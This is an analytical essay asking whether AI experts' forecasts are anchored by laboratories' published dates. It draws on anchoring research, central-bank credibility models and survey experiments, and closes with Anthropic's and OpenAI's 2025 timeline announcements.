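In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the largest review of the evidence, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 effect sizes and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. The effect remained large after they corrected for extensive publication bias. If AI experts' forecasts had a standard deviation of 15 years, an effect of this size would make the average forecast about 12 years later among experts shown a late date than among those shown an early one. However, about 94% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the effects rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting. Effects were weaker or absent when the number was incidental or random, or when it measured something different from the answer, such as a height shown before a question about a price.

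Anchoring replicates best when the number is on the same scale as the answer, looks relevant, and is explicitly compared with the answer. A published date for an AI milestone is on the same scale as a forecast and looks relevant, and a survey question that quotes the date can easily prompt the comparison. But people also have the most reason to learn from relevant numbers. Random numbers can still anchor guesses about calendar years. Russo and Shoemaker reported in 1989 that college-educated people's guesses about when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe followed dates computed from their own telephone numbers. But those people had probably given little thought to Attila, while AI experts have often thought about AI timelines.

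### What reduces anchoring

Warning people about anchoring beforehand does not seem to reduce it, based on three replications with 657 participants (Röseler, 2024). Participants who enjoyed thinking hard were no less anchored than the others.

The evidence on incentives is mixed. Schley and Weingarten found weaker anchoring in studies that offered incentives, but those studies may differ from others in other ways. For example, studies that pay participants may be more likely to concern purchases, where anchoring is weaker anyway. Assigning incentives at random avoids this problem. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* describes a preregistered experiment that did this with 1,968 participants, testing many features of anchoring experiments together. Incentives made little or no difference. This agrees with Tversky and Kahneman's finding that payment for accuracy did not reduce anchoring,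 and suggests that offering prizes to AI forecasters would not be enough to prevent it.

Another approach is to consider the opposite by listing reasons the anchor might be wrong before answering. For example, a forecaster who has just read a target of 2028 would write down what could delay the milestone. This should work well if anchors act by bringing supporting reasons to mind, as the selective accessibility theory holds. Debiasing reduced anchoring in both the meta-analysis and the metastudy, which is encouraging, but those results are for debiasing in general, not this exercise in particular. The metastudy's results also fitted insufficient adjustment better than selective accessibility, so the case for considering the opposite shouldn't rest on selective accessibility.

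A survey can also ask for each person's own estimate before showing them any number, so that at least one answer is not influenced by the survey's own numbers. Numbers the person saw earlier can still influence that answer, and an AI expert has probably read several laboratories' dates before opening the questionnaire. The survey's numbers can also influence any revised estimate the person gives afterwards. Moving the number to an earlier page is no substitute for asking first, because a page break between the anchor and the estimate had little or no effect in the metastudy.

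The economists in Campbell and Sharpe's data saw new figures every month, which is some of the best feedback available to any forecaster, but their consensus still leaned toward past values over 16 years. Feedback should help, because people who see their errors can learn to correct them, but frequent feedback is evidently not enough. It might still be necessary, and the bond traders do seem to have learned from the same figures.

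Knowledge may also reduce anchoring, since people in the metastudy who said they knew more about a question anchored less. This is only a correlation, but it fits the gap between estate agents and students. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* describes earlier findings that more precise prices anchor amateurs more strongly, while a very precise price, such as €978,781.63 for a house, can backfire with experts. The metastudy, however, found little or no effect of precision overall, so it isn't clear that a target of "March 2028" would affect AI experts differently from a target of "2028".

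*Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* suggests that survey organisers can't recruit only people who resist anchoring, because most tasks don't measure an individual's susceptibility consistently. An experiment can show that a group of experts anchored on a date without showing which of them did.

### What is different about AI milestones

The experts in these studies valued a house they had just seen, sentenced a defendant, or forecast a figure that would soon be public. Someone who forecasts when AGI will arrive may wait decades to find out whether she was right. She can get quicker feedback on short-run questions, such as year-end benchmark scores, but skill at those may not carry over to forecasting a milestone in the 2040s.

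She is also less certain than an estate agent, so a number can influence her more. Extreme anchors had larger effects in the metastudy, and a target of 2028 is fairly extreme for someone whose own median year is 2050. But wide uncertainty also increases sensible learning, because someone with little confidence in her own date should learn more from a well-informed source.

The source of the number also matters, because a laboratory, unlike a die, knows more than most forecasters and gains from being believed. Negotiation is a closer parallel, since an opening offer comes from someone who knows her own position and wants a particular result. Orr and Guthrie's meta-analysis of such offers, *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, reports a powerful effect on outcomes. But a buyer can learn from an opening offer what the seller might accept, and the offer can help bring about the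 proposed price. The effect therefore combines anchoring with these other influences, much as a response to a laboratory's announcement does.

A forecaster who thinks laboratories' dates are nearly always too early can treat a laboratory's date of 2028 as a lower limit. Schley and Weingarten found some evidence that anchoring is weaker when people know whether the answer is above or below the anchor. But this knowledge made little or no difference in the metastudy, so the forecaster may choose a later date than the laboratory's that is still too early.

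## What do central banks' targets show about credibility?

A forecaster who discounts an AI laboratory's published date is judging the laboratory's credibility, which is how well she believes its statements predict the outcome. Economists have studied credibility mainly through central banks, many of which announce a target for inflation, such as 2% a year. Professional forecasters publish new inflation forecasts several times a year, and statistical offices report actual inflation every month. Researchers can therefore compare forecasts from before and after an announcement, and see how they change when the bank misses its target.

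Central banks publish targets partly to change forecasts. McMahon and Rholes, in *Building central bank credibility*, explain that policymakers regard expected inflation as a key determinant of current inflation. A firm that expects other prices to rise by 2% tends to raise its own by about as much, so a target is easier to hit if people believe it. An inflation target can therefore be partly self-fulfilling, like the chip industry's roadmaps.

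### The credibility equation

Bomfim and Rudebusch (1997), in *Opportunistic and Deliberate Disinflation Under Imperfect Credibility*, treat a long-run forecast as a weighted average:

$$F = \lambda T + (1-\lambda)F_0$$

Here T is the target, F<sub>0</sub> is the forecast a person would make without the target, and F is the forecast she makes. The weight λ measures credibility, from 0 if she ignores the target to 1 if she expects exactly what the bank has announced. Bomfim and Rudebusch use the past year's inflation for F<sub>0</sub>. If inflation has been 5% and the target is 3%, someone who expects 4.5% in the long run has a λ of 0.25.

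They suggest that λ could be the probability a person gives to the bank meeting its target, or the share of people who believe that it will. They also distinguish credibility of intent (whether the target is the bank's real goal) from credibility of action (whether the bank could reach the target if it tried). An AI laboratory's date can lack either kind of credibility. The managers may have picked it to hurry their staff, or they may sincerely aim to meet it but not know how to build the system.

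To apply the equation to an AI milestone, we can solve it for λ:

$$\lambda = \frac{F_0 - F}{F_0 - T}$$

If a laboratory's target is 2028, a forecaster's own estimate is 2040 and her stated forecast is 2037, λ is 3/12, or 0.25. If the laboratory then misses an interim goal and she moves her forecast to 2039, λ falls to 1/12, or 0.08, so the laboratory has lost two thirds of its credibility with her.

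This is only true if her own estimate is still 2040. She may also have learned from the missed goal that the milestone is harder to reach than she thought. If her own estimate is now 2042, her stated forecast of 2039 gives a λ of 3/14, or 0.21, and the laboratory has lost very little credibility. Her stated forecasts are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask what date she would give if the laboratory had never published one.

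λ is algebraically the same as the weight on the signal in an information experiment, so it can also include some anchoring. Economists who call all of λ credibility assume that anchoring in the psychologists' sense is small.

If λ is a probability, median years, which AI surveys often ask for, can also exaggerate changes in credibility. A forecaster might give a 25% chance that the milestone arrives in 2028 as announced, and otherwise keep her own forecast, a bell curve centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of 10 years. Her average date would be 2037, as the equation predicts, but her median would be 2035.7, which implies a λ of 0.36 instead of 0.25. If she raised the chance of arrival in 2028 to just over 50%, her median would move to 2028, which implies a λ of 1.

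Bomfim and Rudebusch also model how a bank gains and loses credibility. In one version, people judge the bank by results:

$$\lambda = 1 - 0.67\,|\text{past inflation} - \text{target}|$$

With a target of 3%, λ is 0.33 when inflation is 4% and zero when inflation is 4.5% or more. In another version, people use the bank's current policy to forecast inflation a year ahead, so a bank that acts convincingly gains credibility before inflation has fallen. A third version adds a small bonus for announcing the target. The two economists doubt that the bonus is large, because a bank can easily announce a target and then fail to meet it.

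In simulations using a model of the US economy, a central bank tried to bring inflation down from 5% to 3% under 1,000 different sequences of economic shocks. This took an average of 6.2 years when nobody believed the target and 2.8 years when everybody did, and it caused less than half as much unemployment when everybody believed it. The simulations show how much a target's success could depend on belief in it, but they are not evidence about how people behave.

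### What bond traders and professional forecasters did

Britain adopted an inflation target more than four years before it let its central bank set interest rates, so researchers can examine the target's effect before the bank had the power to act on it.

Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson, in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, measured expectations using bond prices. For a one-year period starting nine years ahead, they compared interest rates on ordinary government bonds with rates on bonds that protect investors from inflation. The difference is the compensation investors demand for inflation in that year. It reflects the risk of inflation as well as the expected rate, and it comes from traders rather than forecasters, but it is available every day.

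When the British government announced a 2.5% inflation target in October 1992, the compensation bond investors demanded for inflation did not noticeably fall. On 6 May 1997, the government unexpectedly announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates independently. The compensation fell by 0.75 percentage points that day and declined further during the year.

Traders seem to have responded to a change in who would be responsible for reaching the target, which was real information about future inflation, rather than to the published number itself. If the number alone had strongly influenced them, the effect should have appeared in 1992. This is evidence that experts can largely ignore an official number they don't trust. But it is only one case, and the 1992 announcement came a month after Britain had dropped out of the European Monetary System, when traders had unusual reasons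 for doubt. They also had money at stake, which most people who forecast AI milestones do not.

Gürkaynak and colleagues then tested whether expectations were anchored in the economists' sense by regressing daily changes in the compensation on surprises in economic news. From 1993 to April 1997, when Britain had a target but no independent central bank, a typical upward surprise in core retail prices raised the compensation by 0.026 percentage points. That is a small daily change, but such responses add up over many announcements. News explained 21% of the variation on announcement days in that period, but only 3% from July 1998 to 2005, when unexpectedly high inflation no longer raised the compensation.

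The comparison between countries gave similar results. In the United States, which had no numerical target in those years, five of the seven kinds of news had a significant effect on compensation. In Sweden, which had a target, news had no significant effect. Countries differ in many other ways, so the change within Britain is better evidence than the contrast with the United States.

Surveys of professional forecasters are consistent with this. At the end of 2001, about two thirds of the forecasters in the Bank of England's survey expected inflation nine quarters later to be within 0.1 percentage points of the 2.5% target. In the American survey, only a third expected inflation to average roughly 2.5% over ten years, and the rest were spread widely between 1.5% and 3.2%. We would expect more agreement about a ten-year average than about a single date nine quarters away, so the difference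 in horizons probably makes the contrast look smaller than it is.

The Bank generally intended to bring inflation back to target within about nine quarters, so 2.5% was the sensible forecast if the British forecasters thought the Bank competent. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that they were biased toward the target.

The United States adopted a 2% inflation target in January 2012. *Thinking Outside the Box* (Binder, Janson and Verbrugge, 2019) followed 35 professional forecasters from then until 2018, using their forecasts of average inflation six to ten years ahead on two measures of consumer prices. It counted a forecast as close to target if it was within 0.2 percentage points of 2% on the official measure and within 0.5 points of 2.2% on the other, which usually runs a little higher.

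Only 31% of forecasts were close to target in 2012, but the share rose to 54% in 2015 and 64% in 2018. None of the 35 forecasters stayed close throughout. The median forecast was near 2% all along because forecasts that were too high roughly offset those that were too low. One forecaster began about a percentage point below target and reached it in mid-2015, while another began a point above and stayed too high until the end of 2018. A group's median forecast for AI could likewise stay near a laboratory's target date even if few of the forecasters believed that date.

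Binder and colleagues assume that professional forecasters knew about the target and attribute their slow convergence to distrust. In their account, some forecasters feared that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would never raise interest rates to control inflation, and changed their minds after it did so in December 2015. Forecasts did move closer to the target from early 2016, but most of the increase in the share close to target, from 31% to 54%, had come by 2015. Forecasters may have been responding to the approaching rate rise, which financial markets increasingly expected during that year, or to something else. The target was the same in 2012 as in 2018, so its existence alone can't explain why forecasters moved toward it gradually.

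The inflation surge of 2021–2023 was a severe test, with US consumer price inflation reaching about 9%. *Out of Bounds* (Binder, Janson and Verbrugge, 2023), the published version of the study, reports that the median long-run forecast had stayed near 2% since 2012, but that individual forecasters' gradual movement toward the target had recently started to reverse. The surge may have caused the reversal, but the forecasts alone don't show why forecasters changed them.

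The credibility equation gives very different results for such a period, depending on what we use for F<sub>0</sub>. Suppose a forecaster expects long-run inflation of 2.4% after a year in which it was 6%. If F<sub>0</sub> is past inflation, λ is 0.9, which means the central bank has kept nearly all its credibility. But few economists would expect 6% inflation to last a decade, even in a country without a target. If the forecaster would have expected 3% without a target, λ is only 0.6.

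Professional forecasters follow central banks as part of their job, but other people may not know the inflation target. After 25 years of inflation targeting, most New Zealand company managers believed that the central bank could control inflation, yet very few could name its target, and their expectations were not anchored to it. People can trust an institution without basing their expectations on its target, so a λ near zero among the public would be weak evidence of distrust.

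### Targets in experimental economies

Economists can use a simulated economy with volunteers to test how much trust a central bank loses by publishing a bad forecast, an experiment no real central bank would run. Participants predict inflation in the next period and earn more money for accurate predictions. A computer then calculates actual inflation, partly from those predictions, and the next round begins. If most participants expect inflation to fall, it tends to fall.

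Arifovic and Petersen (2017), in *Stabilizing expectations at the zero lower bound*, used an experimental economy with interest rates near zero, so the central bank had little room to cut them in a crisis. The bank aimed for either a constant inflation target or one that changed with economic conditions. In some versions, it told participants the changing target, as a number or in words.

Telling participants the central bank's target did not make crises shorter or milder. Participants overreacted to shocks and to past data, and many of the economies fell into severe deflation. Lasting government spending that participants could anticipate did make recessions milder. But when underlying conditions recovered slowly enough, participants became very pessimistic, and neither monetary nor fiscal policy stabilized the economy. An earlier version of the study, *Escaping Expectations-Driven Liquidity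 Traps* (Petersen and Arifovic, 2015), found that a stronger initial recovery also stabilized expectations. Participants apparently needed to see the economy improve, or to have a concrete reason to think it would.

These results are consistent with the bank lacking credibility of action. A participant could believe that the bank wanted higher inflation but doubt that it could raise inflation. The same could happen to an AI laboratory that kept repeating its target date after its systems had stopped improving.

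Under price-level targeting, a central bank that lets inflation fall too low promises to make up the difference with higher inflation later, so anyone who believes the promise should raise her forecast after a miss. Kostyshyna, Yang and Petersen compared several policies in an experimental economy and found that participants mostly extrapolated from the past. Many failed to forecast in the direction the policy required, and under price-level targeting the economies tended to spiral into deflation when interest rates were near zero. Ordinary inflation targeting, which doesn't rely on this promise, restored stability relatively quickly. An AI laboratory that misses an interim goal but keeps its final date similarly promises to catch up. Forecasters may not believe it, even if the laboratory has good reasons for confidence.

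Announcements can still help when they are easy to use. Kryvtsov and Petersen (2019), in *Central bank communication that works*, tested several kinds and found the largest effect when the bank just announced its past interest rate changes. These announcements reduced the volatility of individual price forecasts by about a third and of inflation by about half. They most influenced the less accurate forecasters. The size of the effect didn't depend on how well participants could predict interest rates, so participants probably weren't using the announcements to work out the bank's next move.

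A central bank's projections are closer to an AI laboratory's timeline than its targets are, because projections state what the bank expects to happen. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen (2020), in *Coordinating expectations through central bank projections*, randomly varied whether participants saw projections and what kind they saw. In some groups the automated central bank assumed that participants formed expectations rationally, and in others that they adapted their expectations to past data. Both the content of a projection and the assumptions behind it could affect participants' expectations and the stability of the economy. A projection that accurately predicted people's mistakes could therefore reinforce them.

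Participants may follow a projection because they think it is accurate or because they expect others to follow it. *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* separates these motives by comparing a group economy with one in which each person forecasts alone. Participants gave the projections significantly less credence when they had no one else's forecasts to predict, so much of a projection's influence in a group seems to come from people expecting others to follow it. The central bank in the experiment also had less credibility when it published a range of possible outcomes with probabilities than when it gave a single figure. Forecasters might similarly give less weight to an AI laboratory's date if the laboratory was honest about its uncertainty.

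Participants in these experiments learned to forecast during the session, so they may not behave like professional economists or AI experts. The changes in their forecasts also aren't necessarily a sign of bias, because a target or projection in these experimental economies is informative, and more so if others follow it.

### How far AI laboratories resemble central banks

A central bank has a legal mandate to control inflation and can usually respond to a missed target by changing interest rates, except when they are already near zero. An AI laboratory controls its own budget and research priorities, but not whether a new training method works, how quickly suppliers deliver chips, or what governments allow. A forecaster should therefore be slower to accept a laboratory's date than an independent central bank's target, even if she thinks both institutions are equally honest.

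Coordination also matters less for AI milestones than for inflation. An economist can be right to forecast 2% because firms expect 2% and set their prices accordingly. Investors who believe a laboratory's date may bring the milestone forward by providing money, but agreement among forecasters cannot by itself make a system work. If much of a central bank's influence comes from coordination, its λ is a poor guide to how much weight forecasters should give a laboratory's date.

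Inflation targets and AI targets also differ in who measures the outcome. National statistical offices publish inflation figures, so everyone can see how far inflation is from the target, but an AI laboratory often decides for itself whether it has built what it promised. If a laboratory announces in 2028 that it has an "automated researcher", outsiders may disagree about whether the system qualifies, and each forecaster's view of the laboratory's record will depend on how she defines the term.

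Central banks sometimes change their measures too, but outsiders can adjust for it. In December 2003, the British government lowered its inflation target from 2.5% to 2% and switched to a different price index. The new index had typically shown inflation nearly a percentage point lower, so the change in effect raised the target by a little less than half a point. Gürkaynak and colleagues found that inflation compensation in the bond market rose by about 0.4 percentage points. Traders could calculate the effective change in the target because both indices were public and had long histories. If an AI laboratory redefines its milestone, outsiders may have no figures to calculate how much easier it has become.

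Forecasters can also test inflation targets far more often than AI targets. When a central bank aims for 2% inflation every year, they get new evidence every few months for raising or lowering λ. If a laboratory promises one system by 2028, the only decisive result comes too late to help them forecast that system. Interim goals would provide earlier evidence, but only if the laboratory states them clearly in advance and meeting them is a good predictor of meeting the final goal.

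Finally, inflation can be above or below its target, while AI laboratories' targets are more likely to be too early than too late. The credibility equation does not account for a known bias. If a forecaster drops her own estimate of 2040 and adds four years to the laboratory's 2028, her forecast is 2032 and λ is 8/12, or 0.67, although she is relying entirely on the laboratory's information.

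## What do experiments on AI forecasts show?

The most direct test of whether AI experts anchor on laboratories' dates would randomly show some experts an early date and others a late one. No one appears to have published such an experiment. The closest experiments tested members of the public, workers and employers, and mostly concerned jobs rather than milestones such as AGI. Researchers have also randomly varied the wording of questions to AI experts. This doesn't test anchoring, but it does show how stable the experts' forecasts are when the wording changes.

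### Telling the public when AI will arrive

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 US adults. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group read no timeline. Participants then estimated when automation would reach their own jobs and other people's, and said how worried they were about losing work.

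According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), shorter timelines did not meaningfully change participants' views on when job losses would occur. The earliest and latest dates given to participants were 34 years apart, so an anchoring index of 0.36, as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, would have put those two groups' estimates about 12 years apart. If each group had about 610 people and their estimates had a standard deviation of 30 years, a gap of about 3.4 years, equivalent to an index of 0.1, would have been statistically significant. On those assumptions, the experiment could have missed a small anchoring effect but probably not one as strong as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

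If the estimates had followed the dates, we couldn't have told anchoring from learning, because the text attributed the dates to experts. A lack of response is easier to interpret. It suggests that participants neither anchored much nor learned much, unless two effects cancelled out. For example, someone who found 2026 absurd might have become more sceptical about AI in general, while the number pulled her estimate earlier.

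Participants who read about the rapid development of AI models predicted that automation would come somewhat sooner, so the description may have mattered more than the date attached to it. The results on worry were similar. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three groups who read a timeline were, taken together, more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern.

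When Menon and Zhang looked at each date separately, only the 2060 group was significantly more worried about job loss than the control group. They suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption, which is plausible, but they did not test it. It's also possible that all three texts raised worry by a similar small amount and only one group's increase happened to reach significance. An experimenter could test the credibility explanation by attributing the same date to sources of different standing, or by asking participants how much they believed the date.

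AI experts might respond differently, because they are better able to judge what a laboratory's date tells them.

### Telling workers how many jobs AI will replace

In *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) used a design closer to the psychologists' experiments. They asked full-time workers in the United States and Japan what percentage of current jobs generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years. One group then read that "a well-known study on AI" estimated that AI could replace 14% of current jobs in the future. Another group read the same sentence with 47% instead. Both groups then answered the questions again. The main analysis covers 2,399 American and 1,726 Japanese workers.

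Since the groups differed only in the number they read, the gap that the number caused between their second answers, divided by the 33 points between 14% and 47%, is an anchoring index. It is also the average weight on the signal. Aoki and colleagues estimated it with a regression that allows for each person's first answer:

| Forecast horizon | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.02 | 0.03 |
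| 5 years | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 10 years | 0.07 | 0.11 |

These effects are small. At the ten-year horizon, reading 47% instead of 14% raised the average American's second answer by about 2.3 percentage points and the average Japanese worker's by about 3.6. Learning from the number would also move answers toward it, so anchoring alone probably accounts for even less.

However, participants had committed to an answer before they saw the number. At ten years, 46% of the Americans and 59% of the Japanese gave the same answer twice. People who see a number before forming their own view may move further. The researchers also deliberately left out the name of the study, so participants had little reason to trust the number.

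The number had more influence at longer horizons. In the United States, it also had more influence on people who lacked confidence in their first answers. At ten years, they gave the signal a weight of 0.15, against 0.05 for confident people. Aoki and colleagues point out that this is consistent with Bayesian updating, but anchoring is also stronger when people are uncertain. The horizon may also have mattered because participants took the sentence, which specified only "in the future", as a long-run estimate with little bearing on next year.

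If everyone had read the same number, the experiment would have greatly exaggerated its influence. People who began with high answers tended to lower them whichever number they read, perhaps because some of those first answers were careless, and this drift would have looked like movement toward the number. For the Japanese one-year forecasts, the apparent weight on the number would have been about 0.26, when the true figure was 0.03. The same could happen if researchers showed every AI expert in a survey the same laboratory's date and compared answers from before and after. To avoid this, they would need a second group that saw a different date or none.

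### Giving people expert information

Employers changed their beliefs noticeably when the information came from a named institute and concerned their own line of work. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed 1,736 German tax advisers, most of them self-employed. The advisers estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could already do. Some then saw a chart comparing their answers with scores from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The institute's scores were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. A control group saw only their own answers.

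Most advisers had given estimates below the institute's for every occupation. Among those who saw all four scores, the average estimate rose by 13.1 percentage points for clerks, 12.2 for assistants, 9.1 for advisers and 9.3 for auditors. The control group's estimates hardly changed. The institute had assessed the occupations task by task, so the advisers had good reason to take its scores seriously. But no group saw an arbitrary percentage, so we don't know how much of the shift came from anchoring rather than learning.

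Some advisers saw only the scores for tax advisers and auditors, yet they also raised their estimates for clerks and assistants. They may have concluded that computers can do more tax work of every kind, or the figures of 62% and 57% may have pulled up estimates that started lower. Advisers who had already put clerks above 62% can help distinguish these explanations. They should have raised that estimate if they were learning a general lesson about tax work, but lowered it if they were anchoring.

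Tax advisers' estimates for their own occupation rose, but the size of the increase had no clear relation to the starting estimate. Under simple learning or simple anchoring, people would move a fixed share of the distance to the institute's figure, so those who started further away would move further. With a weight of 0.2 on the institute's 62%, someone who began at 12% would move 10 points and someone who began at 52% would move 2. Many advisers may have read the chart as a reason to answer "somewhat higher" without averaging the institute's figure with their own. In the estimates for clerks and assistants, people who started further away did move further.

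The scores also raised expected revenue growth by 1.6 percentage points and expected profit growth by 2.6, and made firms about 5 points more likely to plan further staff training. This suggests that the advisers believed at least some of what they had seen. If the scores had only changed how they used the percentage scale, as the scale-distortion theory of anchoring holds, their training plans should have stayed the same. Hiring plans did not change, but that is weak evidence against a change of belief, because tax clerks are scarce in Germany and a firm whose clerks become more productive can take on more clients.

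Information can also change people's expectations without giving them a number to copy. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) surveyed 5,147 workers and job-seekers in the United States and Germany in early 2019, before ChatGPT's release. One group read that digital technologies do not necessarily reduce employment, because they can make firms more competitive. The text cited a study in which total working hours had not changed as firms used more of the technology. Reading this text reduced participants' concern about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations compared with a control group.

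Numerical anchoring is unlikely to explain this result, since the text contained no forecast and participants said only whether they expected unemployment to rise or fall, not by how much. Another group read that more qualified workers had displaced less qualified ones, but this text had little effect. Almost 90% of the control group already expected automation to affect social groups unequally, so most readers learned nothing new from it. Participants responded most to what they didn't already believe, as people who are learning should.

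Arntz and colleagues also surveyed participants again later and found that their views had not reverted. This is further evidence of learning if numerical anchoring fades quickly, as Haaland and colleagues believe. But the effect was modest and came from people who were initially pessimistic about technology. Less pessimistic participants changed their minds about other things, such as their own prospects.

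A laboratory's announcement usually gives reasons as well as a date. An experiment could separate their effects by showing one group of AI experts only the reasons and another group only the date. If the date alone affected forecasts as much as the reasons did, anchoring would be a more serious worry, although experts might still infer something from the laboratory's choice of date.

### Asking AI experts the same question in different words

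A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same thing produce different answers. In surveys, it is easy to confuse with anchoring because changing a question's wording often changes its numbers too.

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, have tested the effect of question framing in their surveys of AI researchers. In their 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, they asked a randomly chosen half, for each milestone, for the probability that it would happen by certain years. They asked the other half for the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. If the format made no difference, both sets of answers would give the same curve of probability over time.

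In a 2016 survey, AI researchers' forecasts depended on how the question was asked. Those who were asked when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task gave a median answer of 40 years. Those who were asked for the probability of this happening within 40 years gave a median of only 30%.

This might not be anchoring, because the numbers the two groups read ("50%" and "40 years") were not on the same scale as their answers. Respondents might be more cautious when they have to state a probability. Researchers could test for anchoring by keeping the question format fixed and asking some respondents for probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years, and others at 40, 80 and 160 years. If the two groups gave different probabilities for 40 years, the other time spans would be the likely cause.

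Another random split produced an even larger gap. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116, 69 years later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Slow adoption can't justify the difference, because both questions asked what would be feasible, not what employers would do.

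The two questions used the same formats and the same kinds of numbers, so the difference comes from framing rather than anchoring. The occupations question also came after several questions about particular jobs, including one job that the respondent expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have made a late date seem more reasonable, much as an anchor is supposed to work under the selective accessibility theory. But the respondents named the hard case themselves, and nobody had given them a late date to consider.

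A gap of 69 years between nearly equivalent questions suggests that many AI researchers don't have a settled date in mind. A laboratory's published date could therefore easily influence them, but the gap is not evidence that it does. The same researchers' forecasts are 19 years later than a target of 2028 on one question and 88 years later on the other. Anyone who changed the wording between a first and second survey could therefore mistake the effect of the wording for a huge shift toward the target.

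Surveys like this would be well suited to testing for anchoring on laboratories' dates, since they already divide experts at random. Suppose one group read a laboratory's date of 2028 and another read a published expert median of 2050, and individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 15 years. The experiment would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-year gap between the groups. If AI experts responded as weakly as Aoki and colleagues' workers, with an index of about 0.1, the gap would be only 2.2 years and each group would need about 730 people. The 2023 survey was large enough for that, but a panel of a few hundred experts would be too small.

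### Probabilities of extinction

When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the risk of human extinction from AI, the answers depended heavily on the format of the question. The median was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another, which gave examples of the odds of unlikely events. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. The respondents were apparently members of the public, not AI experts, and most of them probably had little practice with very small probabilities.

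The difference has at least two possible causes. One is the units. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% when asked for a percentage, because 0.000007% is an awkward number to think of, but can easily write "1 in 15 million". Another is the examples. Someone who has just read that a rare accident has odds of 1 in 300,000 might anchor on that figure. She might also learn from the examples how small a probability can be, and use the scale more sensibly.

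An experimenter would need four groups to separate the effect of the units from the effect of the examples. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds, and one group in each pair would see the examples. The experimenter could also test whether the examples work as anchors by showing some people odds near 1 in 1,000 and others odds near 1 in 10 million. The result shows that the public's answers depend heavily on the format, but without these comparisons it doesn't show how much of that is anchoring. It also doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth.

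We shouldn't expect effects of this size on forecasts of dates. A probability can shrink by a factor of a million and still be a meaningful answer, while most forecasts of AI milestones fall within a century or so. People also have far more experience with calendar years than with odds of 1 in 15 million.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

Critics have raised a similar concern about experts' answers to the LEAP panel's question on slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They argue that even the slow scenario describes a lot of progress, so a panelist who expects very little has no option that fits her view. The three descriptions may also suggest that the middle one is the reasonable forecast. If the critics are right, the question makes experts look more optimistic about AI progress than they are.

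One defence of the design is that panelists can treat "slow" as the closest match for anything slower. Leaving out a slower option then loses some detail but doesn't push anyone toward forecasting faster progress. A defender on a discussion forum also appeared to argue that the answers showed no sign of a significant framing effect. A critic replied that nobody could tell this from one version of a question. If AI Impacts had asked only about tasks, it would not have discovered that asking about occupations gave a date decades later.

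The critic is right that answers to a single version of the question can't settle the matter, but that limits the critic's case too. The AI Impacts result shows that wording can have a large effect on AI experts' answers, not that it did in this case. No one appears to have tested the LEAP question by giving a random half of the panel a less ambitious slow scenario, or a fourth option for very little progress. That would measure the effect of framing, whereas a test for anchoring would change only a number in the scenarios, such as the length of a task that AI can complete.

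The result would need careful interpretation, because respondents were predicting how panelists would later choose among the same three descriptions. If the wording draws those panelists toward the moderate scenario, a forecaster who predicts many votes for it is right.

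## Do laboratories' timelines and published scenarios move expert forecasts?

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both published dates for AI systems far more capable than any then available. Many of the experts who forecast AI milestones will have seen these dates, but nobody recorded who saw them or when. We can still look at how experts responded to them and whether their forecasts changed afterwards.

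### What the companies announced

In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. In a web post about them, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". By its definition, such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any interface available to a person working digitally, and reason through tasks on their own for hours, days or weeks. They would also control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

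Anthropic (2025) was more cautious in the submission itself, writing that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which allows for a later date and gives little idea of the probability. But it also stated without qualification that powerful AI would arrive during the current US administration, which ends in January 2029.

A forecaster could reasonably respond to the two wordings differently. Suppose she gives powerful AI a 5% chance of arriving by early 2027 and gives Anthropic's view a weight of 0.2. If she takes "we expect" to mean a 50% chance, she should raise her forecast to 14%. If she takes "could" to mean a 25% chance, she should raise it only to 9%. A researcher would need to know which version she had read to judge whether she had overreacted.

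OpenAI announced its target dates for automating AI research in a livestream on 28 October 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, then summarised them on X. The company was aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2025, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). Altman added, "We may totally fail at this goal". In his post, which Kellogg (2025) reproduces in full in *automated research*, he called these internal goals and said he was publishing them for transparency. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the automated researcher as a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*).

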